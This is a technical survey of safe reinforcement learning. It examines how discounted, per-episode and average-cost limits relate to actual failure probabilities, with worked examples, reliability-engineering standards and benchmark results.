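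The same difficulty can arise whenever two totals have different discount factors. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that a system with finitely many states and actions may have no memoryless policy that is even nearly optimal. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy depends on the time only up to a certain step and is memoryless afterwards, like the policy of doing ten jobs. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for finding the best policy when the objective and the limit have different discount factors.

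The usual argument for memoryless policies replaces any policy with a memoryless one that has the same expected number of visits to each state and action. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) explains that this typically requires either discounting or a system that always reaches an end state and has a single target set. Without either, the argument fails, and the paper's agent has to remember which targets it has already reached and switch policies accordingly.

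Sometimes there is no best policy. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, study an agent that has to reach a target with the highest possible probability at the lowest discounted cost. In their example, waiting is free and moving to the target costs 1. The longer the agent waits, the lower its discounted cost, but if it waits forever it never arrives. They prove that a memoryless policy can always come arbitrarily close to the lowest cost, for example by moving with a tiny probability at each step. However, when the requirement is a limit such as the robot's 1%, rather than the highest possible probability of reaching the target, memoryless policies can be much worse than the best one.

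In practice, designers often discount the cost less than the reward, as Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, observe. Their method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, which gives the policy a form of memory. When a proposed action would exceed the budget, the method mixes in the action that it estimates to be safest. The expected discounted cost then exceeds the budget by at most

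2Δ / (1 − γ_c),

where Δ is the largest error in the learned cost estimates and γ_c is the discount factor for the cost. For an error of 0.00001, this is 0.002 at γ_c = 0.99 and 0.2 at γ_c = 0.9999. The second figure is 20 times a 1% limit. A low γ_c doesn't solve the problem, because the limit must then shrink by γ_c^T. At γ_c = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the errors would have to be about 2 × 10^−9 or less for the excess to stay below the corrected limit.

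### Limiting a probability directly

A direct limit on the failure probability needs no discount factor or correction, but Mestres and colleagues found that it tended to stall learning. They suspect the signal was too sparse, because the agent learns only whether a whole run was safe. They returned to a discounted cost and added a term that rises as the robot approaches an unsafe state, so the agent gets some warning before it fails. Chen and colleagues trained policies with a direct limit, but on simpler tasks than controlling a humanoid.

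When the task has a goal, the designer can set a minimum probability of success instead. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) require an agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state on the way, with probability at least p. In the simplest version, a run that succeeds after N steps is worth γ^N and every other run is worth 0. Discounting can only lower the value of a success, so any policy with an average value of at least p meets the requirement, with no correction for the horizon. The probability of failing before reaching the target is then at most 1 − p. Yun and colleagues prove for a similar value that discounting doesn't change which states have any chance of success.

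The requirement behind this guarantee is hard to meet on long tasks. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, even a policy that always succeeds meets it only if it needs about ten steps or fewer. With 100 steps, its value is 0.37. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues divide the value by an estimate of the average of γ^N over successful runs, which approximately recovers the success probability. In simulated robot tasks, their method had lower costs than earlier methods and met the requirement more often. But the corrected value is only an estimate, so a policy that appears to meet the requirement may not.

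## What does a limit per episode leave out?

Agents usually train in episodes, runs that end after a fixed number of steps even if nothing has gone wrong. If the first failure has cost 1, everything else has cost 0 and costs aren't discounted, the expected cost of an episode from step 0 to step T equals P(τ ≤ T). This probability is assessed at step 0 and covers only failures within that episode.

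### Failures after the cut-off

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second from 220 metres away. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The episode lasts 10 seconds, the reward is the distance covered, and hitting the wall has a cost of 1. A car that never brakes is 20 metres from the wall when the episode ends. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 metres per second, but the episode's cost is 0. A car that starts braking a quarter of a second before the end, just in time to stop, covers 25 centimetres less during the episode and also has a cost of 0. The agent therefore gets more reward by not braking, and a larger penalty for hitting the wall makes no difference because the crash happens after the episode ends.

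*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) covers such states in systems without randomness. Its "viability kernel" is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A system that leaves this set will fail within a finite time, whatever the controller does. Massiani and colleagues prove that, over unlimited time, any large enough finite penalty for failure makes the best controller avoid failure whenever it can. This guarantee doesn't cover the car's agent, because its episodes end too early.

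The repair is a cost on the final state. Let ρ(s) be the probability of ever failing from state s under whichever policy acts after the cut-off. A run that ever fails either does so by step T or survives until then and fails later, so

P(τ < ∞) = P(τ ≤ T) + E[1{τ > T} × ρ(s_T)].

The expected cost therefore equals the probability of ever failing if every episode that ends without a failure adds a terminal cost of ρ(s_T). For the car that never brakes, the terminal cost is 1. For the rover on the narrow path, stopping after step 2 gave an expected cost of 0.040. The rover is then back at position 2 with probability 0.32, and its risk there is 1/17, so the terminal cost raises the expected cost to 0.040 + 0.32 / 17 = 0.059, the correct value.

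The terminal cost is hard to estimate because it depends on events that don't appear in training. Running the simulator for longer would show them, but designers cut episodes off to avoid those longer runs. The right value also changes whenever the policy changes, and errors in it add directly to the total, so an average underestimate of 0.01 is enough to use up a 1% limit. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) designs a finite-horizon cost and constraint to match an infinite-horizon problem, and notes that computing them exactly requires a set of multidimensional integrals even if the designer knows the distribution of the disturbances.

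If the risk per step never falls below some fixed positive amount, ρ is 1 in every state, so it can't be used to tell a good final state from a bad one. *EigenSafe* (2025) instead aims to measure how the probability of still being safe declines over a long horizon.

Control engineers often replace the terminal cost with a restriction on the final state. In model predictive control, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) keeps ordinary obstacle constraints along the plan and adds one learned constraint at its end, so that the robot can't plan to finish where a collision is inevitable. This needs only one evaluation of the learned function per optimisation step, but the guarantee assumes that the learned set of safe states is exact and that the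 observed obstacles don't change. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) designs a set of final states for random systems so that a chance constraint still holds when a simple fixed controller takes over. Massiani and colleagues note that safe sets are often difficult to compute.

### Risk over many episodes

Kushwaha and colleagues describe limits on failure probability as applying throughout an agent's lifetime. A limit per episode covers the whole lifetime only if that lifetime is one episode. If episodes are independent and each has failure probability δ, the probability of at least one failure in n episodes is 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

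| Episodes | Chance of at least one failure at 1% per episode | Failure probability per episode that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Short episodes make a limit look stricter than it is. Mestres and colleagues trained a drone in ten-second episodes, with a target of at most a 5% chance of entering an unsafe state per episode. Their drone was safer than this target, but one that only just met it, with the same independent risk in every ten seconds, would have a 26% chance of entering an unsafe state within a minute and a 95% chance within ten minutes.

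The risk of failure also accumulates over training episodes. Vignola and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, that every policy their agent runs while learning meets the expected-cost limit. With a cost of 1 per failure and a limit of 0.01, that still permits one expected failure per 100 training episodes.

If episodes aren't independent, the total failure probability can be lower or higher than if they were. Suppose that 1% of warehouses have a floor that confuses the robot's sensors, and that the robot fails in every episode there and in none elsewhere. In a randomly chosen warehouse, the probability of at least one failure is 1% over one episode and still 1% over 100. By the union bound, the total is at most n × δ, so dividing the acceptable total by the number of episodes always gives a safe limit per episode, but the limit may be much too strict.

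*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) makes the same objection to dividing a mission's risk among its steps. The division ignores that violations at neighbouring steps tend to occur together.

### When the real failure has no reset

After a failure, a simulator resets the system to its starting state and begins the next episode. This is realistic for a warehouse that can replace a broken robot overnight, but not for a mission with only one spacecraft.

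Suppose we plan to run 1,000 episodes. A careful policy fails in 0.1% of them and does one unit of work in each of the others. A fast policy fails in 1% and does 1.2 units in each of the others.

| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected work if every failure is followed by a reset | 999 | 1,188 |
| Expected work if the first failure ends everything | 632 | 119 |

Both policies meet a 1% limit per episode, so an agent that trains with resets will choose the fast one. The designer can correct this by treating the whole service life as a single episode, in which a failure also ends all later rewards, but that episode is 1,000 times as long, which makes learning harder. The designer can instead keep the short episodes and add the value of the episodes lost to the penalty for failure, but that value depends on how well the policy would have done in them.

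Resets also hide the effects of the cut-off. In the simulator, the car that didn't brake starts its next episode 220 metres from the wall. On a real road it would start 20 metres away, and no policy could then meet the limit.

### Dividing the cost by the episode length

Paternain and colleagues and Chen and colleagues limit the share of an episode spent in F, which amounts to charging 1/(T + 1) for each failed step instead of 1. A share lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to mistake for a failure probability. If a failure starts at step t and never ends, the total is

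(T + 1 − t) / (T + 1),

which falls from 1 at step 0 to 1/(T + 1) at the last step. Late failures therefore count for less, although nobody has discounted anything. The next table shows this for episodes of 1,000 steps, numbered 0 to 999, in which 1% of runs end in a permanent failure.

| Step at which the failure starts | Expected entry cost | Expected per-step cost | Expected per-step cost divided by 1,000 |
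|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The undivided cost is right for a failure at the last step but 1,000 times too high for one at the start. Dividing the cost corrects the figure for a failure at the start but makes it 1,000 times too low for one at the last step. This undercount grows with episode length, because ten failed steps are 1% of a 1,000-step episode but only 0.1% of a 10,000-step one.

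The division does no harm if the designer also divides the limit, as Paternain and colleagues do with their tightened limit of δ/(T + 1). Chen and colleagues note that the timing does not matter when δ is 0, because the limit on the average and the limit on the probability are then equivalent.

### The limit seen from the middle of a run

A policy can meet its limit at step 0 and still reach states from which it will almost certainly fail. Suppose there is fog in 1% of runs, and a car never crashes in clear weather. A 1% limit then allows the car to crash in every foggy run, even if it could have slowed down with little loss of reward. Such a policy meets its limit even though the probability of a crash is 100% once fog has appeared.

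*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives a similar example about a person who wants to limit the risk of going broke before retirement. If the chance of winning the lottery is below one in eleven, the best policy after a win is to squander the money. A win is so unlikely that what follows it hardly affects the risk calculated at the start.

Wang and Gros prove that the limit does hold on average. Among runs that are still safe at any given step, the average probability of staying safe until the end is at least the level required at the start. The limit also means that at most 2% of runs can ever reach a remaining failure probability of 50% or more, because at least half of those runs go on to fail and at most 1% of all runs fail.

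### Recursive constraints

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Crossing rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. Tunnel A has rocks with probability 0.5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. A warning therefore raises the probability of rocks to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. Without a warning, the expected cost is 2. The average is 5, so always taking tunnel A meets the limit, and this policy has the highest reward. But in half of all runs, the rover enters tunnel A despite a warning, when its expected cost is 8. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

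Their recursive constraint requires that, at every point in a run, the expected cost of the actions so far plus the expected cost of the rest of the run stay within the original limit. After a warning, tunnel A would bring the total to 8, so the rover may not take it. They compared the two kinds of limit on several simulated tasks, counting a run as a violation if the expected cost of the actions taken exceeded the limit.

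| Task and cost limit | Where the limit applies | Violations | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnel example, 5 | Start only | 51% | 12.00 | 5.19 |
| | Every point | 0% | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Larger cave, 1 | Start only | 50% | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| | Every point | 0% | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Rock collecting, 1 | Start only | 36% | 10.78 | 0.95 |
| | Every point | 0% | 6.61 | 0.96 |

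The recursive constraint eliminated violations in all three tasks but cut the average cost by more than half in only one. In the simplified tunnel example, tunnel B also has an expected cost of 5, so the rover gives up reward without reducing the average damage. Some of the lost reward in rock collecting may be due to the solver, which is less efficient on large problems.

When the agent can see that it has failed, the effect of the recursive constraint depends on what the designer assigns a cost to. If the failure state costs 1, any run that enters it exceeds every limit below 1, so the constraint rules out all policies that could fail. If each action instead costs its probability of causing a failure at the next step, the constraint limits the sum of these probabilities along each path, as in Dimitrova and colleagues' conservative method.

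*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) keeps the original limit but adds the remaining allowance to the state. At each step the policy divides its allowance among the possible next states. If the limit applies to the average, the rover can allot 8 to the case with a warning and 2 to the case without one. Later decisions then agree with the original plan, but the rover still takes tunnel A after a warning.

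Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for a different rule, which requires the probability of ever failing to stay below a threshold from every state, and the agent to take the least dangerous action where that is impossible. A simple learner may never settle on a policy under this rule. In their example, a tempting action has a failure probability of 82% if the agent takes it once and is careful afterwards, and 89% if the agent takes it every time. With a threshold of 85%, a careful agent judges the action acceptable and starts taking it every time, finds that the risk is now 89%, goes back to being careful, and repeats the cycle. Their method prevents this by permitting an action only if its estimated risk is below the threshold at every horizon up to N steps.

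A limit that must hold at every point may be impossible to meet. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which the system is allowed to spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half of all runs enter a part of the system where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the agent does, so no policy meets the limit in every run. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what the agent's decisions can still affect. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) instead relaxes the limit by the smallest amount that makes it achievable again.

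Giving every new plan a fresh 1% allowance would let the risk build up as it does over many episodes. Wang and Gros avoid this by requiring each new plan to keep at least a set fraction, such as 99.999%, of the previous plan's probability of staying safe from the current state. The previous plan always meets this requirement, so the controller always has a plan it can use. The probability of a safe mission is then at least the first plan's probability of staying safe multiplied by all the fractions.

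## What does a limit on average cost say about catastrophe?

Some systems have no last step. A power grid or a fleet of warehouse robots runs for years, and if failures keep happening, the undiscounted total cost grows without limit. Designers of such systems can limit the long-run cost per step instead:

J = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ d.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) presents a limit on average cost and a limit on discounted cost as alternative safety constraints. For a catastrophe, the average cost J can be the probability of ever failing, the failure rate, the share of time out of service, or always 0, depending on what the designer assigns a cost to and whether anyone restores the system after a failure.

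### Permanent failure

Suppose failure is permanent and the only cost is a one-time cost of 1 for entering the failure state. The total cost of a run is then at most 1, so its average over T steps is at most 1/T, which goes to 0 as T grows. Every policy has a long-run average cost of 0, even one that destroys the system at step 1, so a limit on that average does not rule out any policy.

A cost of 1 at every step in the failure state makes J exactly the probability of ever failing. The proof has two lines:

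1. The system never leaves F, so it is in F at step t exactly when τ ≤ t, and the average cost over the first T steps is (1/T) × [P(τ ≤ 0) + P(τ ≤ 1) + … + P(τ ≤ T − 1)].
2. P(τ ≤ t) approaches P(τ < ∞) as t grows, and the running average of such a sequence approaches the same value, so J = P(τ < ∞).

Unlike a discounted cost, J doesn't depend on when the failure happens, but the average cost over a finite run does. The controller that fails with probability 0.0001 at each step has J = 1, because it is certain to fail eventually. Its average cost is 0.048 over the first 1,000 steps, 0.37 over 10,000 steps, by which time 63% of runs have failed, and 0.90 over 100,000 steps. A designer who estimates J from simulations will underestimate it unless the simulations run for much longer than the system usually survives.

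Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, use the equality to calculate the highest probability of staying safe forever from each state. They give the agent a reward of 1 for every step in the safe set and treat every state outside the set as absorbing. Otherwise the system could leave the set and return with little effect on the average. They prove that the best long-run average reward from a state equals this probability.

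Their method also avoids the earlier problem with undiscounted risk, where any number solves the recursion for a robot parked in a safe state. The average-reward equations have two unknowns per state, the long-run average g and a "bias" h, which accounts for what happens before the system settles down. The equations reduce to g + h = 1 + h for the parked robot, so g is 1, and to g + h = 0 + h for a wrecked robot, so g is 0. A linear program can solve them without a discount factor if the designer knows the transition probabilities and the number of states is finite. In simulations of an inverted pendulum and a point mass, Omidi and colleagues found that their method converged faster and gave better results than a discounted method.

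### The failure rate

Suppose someone restores the system to the same working condition after every failure, and each failure has an entry cost of 1. Let m be the mean time between failures, in steps. After n failures, about n × m steps have passed, so the number of failures per step approaches 1/m as n grows. By this renewal argument, J is the failure rate, 1/m. If the controller is back in service by the next step, m is 10,000 and J is 0.0001.

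If repairs take 50 steps, m rises to 10,050 and the failure rate falls slightly, because a controller can't fail while it is under repair. If every failed step costs 1, J is instead the share of time out of service, 50 / 10,050, or about 0.5%. The next table shows J for the same controller in each case.

| After a failure | Entry cost | Per-step cost |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never works again | 0 | 1 |
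| The repair takes 50 steps | 0.0000995 | 0.0050 |
| The controller works again at the next step | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The probability that the first failure has happened by any given step is the same in all six cases, but the controller meets a limit of 0.001 in four of them and exceeds it in two.

### From a rate to a probability

A failure rate gives an upper bound on the failure probability if the system starts in its steady state, which means that the starting state has the same distribution as the state at a random moment in the distant future. The probability that a failure begins at any given step is then exactly the rate ν. By the union bound,

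P(failure within T steps) ≤ T × ν.

| Steps | Bound for the restored controller | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The bound is close to the true probability when T is much shorter than the mean time between failures, but uninformative once T reaches that mean. To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ over T steps, the designer must set the limit on the average entry cost to δ/T, similar to the tightened limit of Paternain and colleagues.

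Some guarantees in safe reinforcement learning bound only the average cost. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a filter that allows only actions it predicts to be safe. With this filter, the long-run average cost is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that an action predicted to be safe fails and ε is the long-run share of steps with no safe action available. If a safe action is always available, the bound is δ. With δ = 0.01, an agent can meet this bound and still have a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps.

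### Clusters and early disasters

Systems with the same failure rate can have very different failure probabilities. For example, the restored controller and one whose failures come in clusters both have a mean time between failures of 10,000 steps. After each restoration, the clustered controller has a 90% chance of failing again at the next step, and otherwise it runs for about 100,000 steps.

| | Isolated failures | Clustered failures |
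|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of any failure in 1,000 steps from a random moment | 9.5% | about 1% |
| Chance of failure at the step after a restoration | 0.01% | 90% |

The last row also shows why the bound requires a steady-state start. The bound for a single step is 0.01%, but an operator who has just restarted the clustered controller faces a 90% risk.

The average also does not change with any finite number of early catastrophes. If a reactor controller causes 50 meltdowns in its first year and none afterwards, the cost of those meltdowns divided by T shrinks to 0 as T grows, so the controller has the same average as one that never causes a meltdown. A bound that assumes a steady state doesn't cover these meltdowns, because they happen before the steady state begins.

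### The assumption of a single recurring class

Much of the theory of average cost assumes that a system always ends up in the same set of states. A recurring class is a set of states that the system never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) assumes that the MDP is unichain, meaning that every policy leads to exactly one recurring class, perhaps after passing through other states. The paper describes this assumption as the basis of the policy gradient theorem for average rewards, a formula that many learning algorithms use to improve a policy.

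A weaker assumption is that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the best long-run average the same from every starting state. An MDP that needn't satisfy either assumption is called multichain.

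Both assumptions are plausible when someone repairs every failure, but they don't hold when failure is permanent. The destroyed state of a spacecraft is a recurring class by itself, and if the spacecraft could also stay safe forever, there is at least one other class. *RECREG* (2026), which trains a backup policy to keep an agent safe, divides the system into an absorbing unsafe class and at least one safe class. For the rover on the narrow path, the two classes are the bottom of the cliff and the base. Its average cost per step is 24.7%, 5.9% or 1.2%, depending on which of the three positions it starts from.

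If a designer includes permanent failure in the model and still assumes a single class, that class has to be the failed state, because the system can never leave it. Every policy is then certain to fail. Each has an average per-step cost of 1 and an average entry cost of 0, so neither average differs between good and bad policies. The weaker assumption has the same consequence, since no policy leads from the failed state to any other.

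Losing the single class also undermines the usual method of adjusting a penalty weight λ, which relies on strong duality. Strong duality means that, with the right λ, the best penalised score equals the best reward under the limit. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove strong duality for weakly communicating systems when policies choose actions from the current state alone.

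The proof is harder than for unichain systems, where the problem is a linear program. Suppose an agent can stay in room A, stay in room B or walk between them. A memoryless policy can spend half its time in each room while walking arbitrarily rarely, but it can't do so without ever walking. The set of achievable long-run behaviours is therefore missing some points on its edge. Yu and colleagues show that the missing points don't change the best value. Their argument needs at least one policy with a single recurring class that covers all the states the agent can keep revisiting. Multichain systems may have no such policy, so Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality holds for them.

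With permanent failure it can fail badly. Take the earlier example of an agent that can wait or make an attempt. Give it a reward of 1 for every step after a success and a cost of 1 for every step after a failure, so that the averages are the probabilities of success and failure. A memoryless policy either waits forever or ends in success 90% of the time and failure 10% of the time. With a limit of 9%, the best average reward is therefore 0. The penalised score is

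success probability − λ × (failure probability − 0.09).

At λ = 9, waiting and attempting both score 0.81, and at any other λ one of them scores higher. The penalty method therefore never gives a value below 0.81, although the best value for memoryless policies is 0. An agent that makes a single random choice at the start can reach 0.81, but an algorithm finds this policy only if its search includes policies of this kind.

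*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) extends learning methods to systems with several recurrent classes, but it doesn't include a constraint. The linear program of Omidi and colleagues also covers these systems, but it maximises safety without trading it off against reward.

### What learning algorithms guarantee

Recent work on average-cost limits mostly concerns how quickly an agent learns to meet them. Yu and colleagues measure the total violation over T steps, which, when cost counts failures, is the number of failures minus the number the limit allows. Their algorithm keeps this to order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier bound in their setting. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reaches order √T by adding a running tally of the violation to the state. In both cases the violation per step shrinks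 to 0 as T grows, so the agent meets the limit in the long run.

These guarantees are weak for rare failures. A limit of 0.0001 failures per step allows 100 failures in a million steps. For the same million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors, so an agent could fail many times more often than the limit allows and still satisfy the bound.

The violation measure is also a signed sum, so a safe period offsets an unsafe one. An agent that fails 100 times in its first 1,000 steps and never again has a total violation of 0 after a million steps. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls such a measure "soft" and says it is standard for long-run average limits. A "hard" measure adds up only the amounts over the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk per episode and an agent alternates between policies with risks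 of 0% and 2%. Its soft violation stays near 0, while its hard violation grows by one percentage point every second episode.

Small limits cause another difficulty, because the algorithm has to allow for large penalty weights. Yu and colleagues assume that some policy stays below the limit by a known margin, which gives them an upper bound on the best penalty weight. In the state-augmentation paper, that bound is 1 divided by the margin. If the limit is 0.0001 failures per step, the margin is at most 0.0001, so the bound is at least 10,000.

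### How engineers choose between the measures

Reliability engineers have long had to choose between the same quantities. In fault-tree analysis, they work out how failures of parts combine to cause a system failure, called the "top event". They can then calculate either the expected number of top events during a mission or the probability of at least one, which is called the system's unreliability. Expected numbers are convenient because a regulator can add them up across nuclear plants.

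NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) notes that the figure for the top event is usually a probability, but is sometimes an expected number, which can exceed 1. For a part with a constant failure rate λ (not the penalty weight), the handbook gives the probability of failure within time t as

P = 1 − e^(−λt),

or about λt when λt is below 0.1. The controller is at the edge of this range at 1,000 steps, where λt is 0.1 and P is 0.095. One example from the space shuttle is a burst disk, a part designed to rupture under excess pressure, with an external leakage rate of 0.0000255 per hour. Over a mission of 217.5 hours, λt is 0.00555 and P is 0.00553, so the difference hardly matters.

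IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses two measures depending on how often a system has to act. For a system that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, it limits the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. For one that has to act more often or continuously, it limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. At the strictest of its four levels, the probability has to be below 1 in 10,000 and the frequency below 1 in 100 million per hour.

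In this section's terms, the hourly figure is an average entry cost and the on-demand figure is an average per-step cost. A valve can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection, so its chance of not working when needed is the share of time it spends failed but undetected. For standby equipment, NASA approximates this share as half the failure rate times the interval between inspections. For example, a valve that fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour and is inspected every 1,000 hours is out of order 0.5% of the time. If an emergency happens once every ten years, the valve will fail to stop one about every 2,000 years.

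This calculation assumes that emergencies come at random times. If the earthquake that causes the emergency also jams the valve, the share of time the valve is out of order is almost useless for estimating the risk.

Aviation regulators use a rate but call it a probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines the "average probability per flight hour" as the expected number of times a failure condition occurs over the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. For a catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, this figure should be on the order of one in a billion or less.

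The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The goal is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an airplane's systems together. If a large airplane has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have at most a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

Suppose 5,000 airplanes of one type fly 60,000 hours each, or 300 million hours in total. A condition exactly at the limit would then occur 0.3 times on average, with a 26% chance of occurring at least once. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be 30. The FAA's verbal standard is that such a condition isn't expected to occur at all during the life of the type. The FAA treats the numerical figure as a guideline that can't establish compliance on its own.

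The FAA also limits how far manufacturers can average. If a condition can arise only during landing, the guidance requires them to divide its probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. A probability of 5 in a billion per flight then counts as 5 in a billion per hour, which is too high even with the factor of three that the FAA may tolerate. Spread over a ten-hour flight, the same risk would be 0.5 in a billion per hour and would meet the target. A calculation for the average flight also isn't enough if a leak becomes critical only on longer flights.

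The average can also mislead when a failure is hidden. If one of two redundant parts has failed unnoticed, every flight until the next inspection is far more dangerous than the average flight. US rules therefore require manufacturers to eliminate such failures as far as practical. The rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and under the guidance, a low calculated probability doesn't justify an exception.

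## How often do policies trained under expected-cost limits actually fail?

Most experiments in safe reinforcement learning don't show how often policies fail, because researchers usually report the average cost per episode rather than the share of episodes with a failure. Where they have counted failures, the results vary widely. In one recent benchmark comparison, a standard method for limiting expected cost exceeded its limit in 22% to 74% of episodes, depending on the task. In another, the best cost-constrained method was unsuccessful in 5% to 20% of runs. Neither comparison involved a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and neither was large enough to verify a failure probability of one in a million.

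### What the benchmarks count

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, set most of the conventions that researchers still use. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, has navigation tasks and velocity tasks. In the navigation tasks, an agent must reach goals while avoiding hazards. In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid runs as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. Each step in a hazard or above the speed limit normally costs 1, and the episode then continues, usually up to 1,000 steps. The usual limit on the average total cost per episode is 25.

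This limit is far above 1, so it doesn't bound the probability of a violation. If the average cost is exactly 25 per 1,000-step episode, anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of episodes can contain a violation.

Training also uses two different cost totals. OmniSafe, a widely used open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, by default compares the limit with the average undiscounted cost of an episode to set how heavily training penalizes cost. But it decides which actions to penalize using the cost critic, a network that predicts future costs and is trained with a discount factor of 0.99. An action that makes a violation certain 500 steps later adds only 0.7% of that violation's cost to the critic's target.

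*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) applies the limit of 25 to a discounted total in its equations. At γ = 0.99, that would allow about 250 costly steps in an episode if they were spread evenly. But in its comparison, the standard methods that adjust a penalty weight λ averaged undiscounted totals of 16 to 28 on the navigation tasks, so in practice the limit probably applied to the undiscounted total.

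Some researchers do use a cost or a label that marks a failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, failure is permanent and incurs a one-time cost of 1. Pan and colleagues give their cost-constrained baselines a large cost for every unsafe step and a limit of 0. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) drops the cost and gives the planner a target failure probability.

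| Setting | Does a violation end the run? | Cost | Cost discount | Limit | Measure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, with constrained policy optimisation or an adjusted penalty weight | No | 1 per step | 0.99 for the critic, none for the average | 25 | Average cost per episode |
| Wagener and colleagues, including a learned safety critic | Yes, failure is permanent | 1 once | 0.99 | 0.01 | Violations in training, safety afterwards |
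| Baselines in Pan and colleagues | No | 20 per unsafe step | 0.99 | 0 | Share of runs that reach the target safely |
| Moss and colleagues | One failure marks the whole run | None, only a yes/no label | None for the label | 1% or 5% | Share of runs that fail |

The second limit in the table bounds the probability of failing before a random stopping time, which comes after 99 steps on average. The third rules out failure entirely, in theory. The fourth limits the failure probability itself, but the planner isn't guaranteed to meet it. Mestres and colleagues' per-step limit would also have been small enough to bound a failure probability if they hadn't discounted the cost.

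### How often episodes go over the limit

For *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with each of six random seeds, then counted the episodes in the last fifth of training whose total cost stayed within the limit of 25. This covers about 12,000 episodes per method on each of the two "Goal" tasks, which have 1,000-step episodes, and about 24,000 on each of the two "Circle" tasks, which have 500-step episodes. The table gives the share of episodes that went over the limit.

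| Task | Constrained policy optimisation | Extreme-value method (EVO) | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 74.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Point robot, Circle | 22.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Car robot, Goal | 74.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Car robot, Circle | 42.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Constrained policy optimisation limits the average cost. The average cost stayed above the limit of 25 for long periods, so the method's result was poor partly because training failed to enforce the limit. But a policy that met the limit could still have exceeded 25 in almost every episode, for example with a cost of 25.2 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest.

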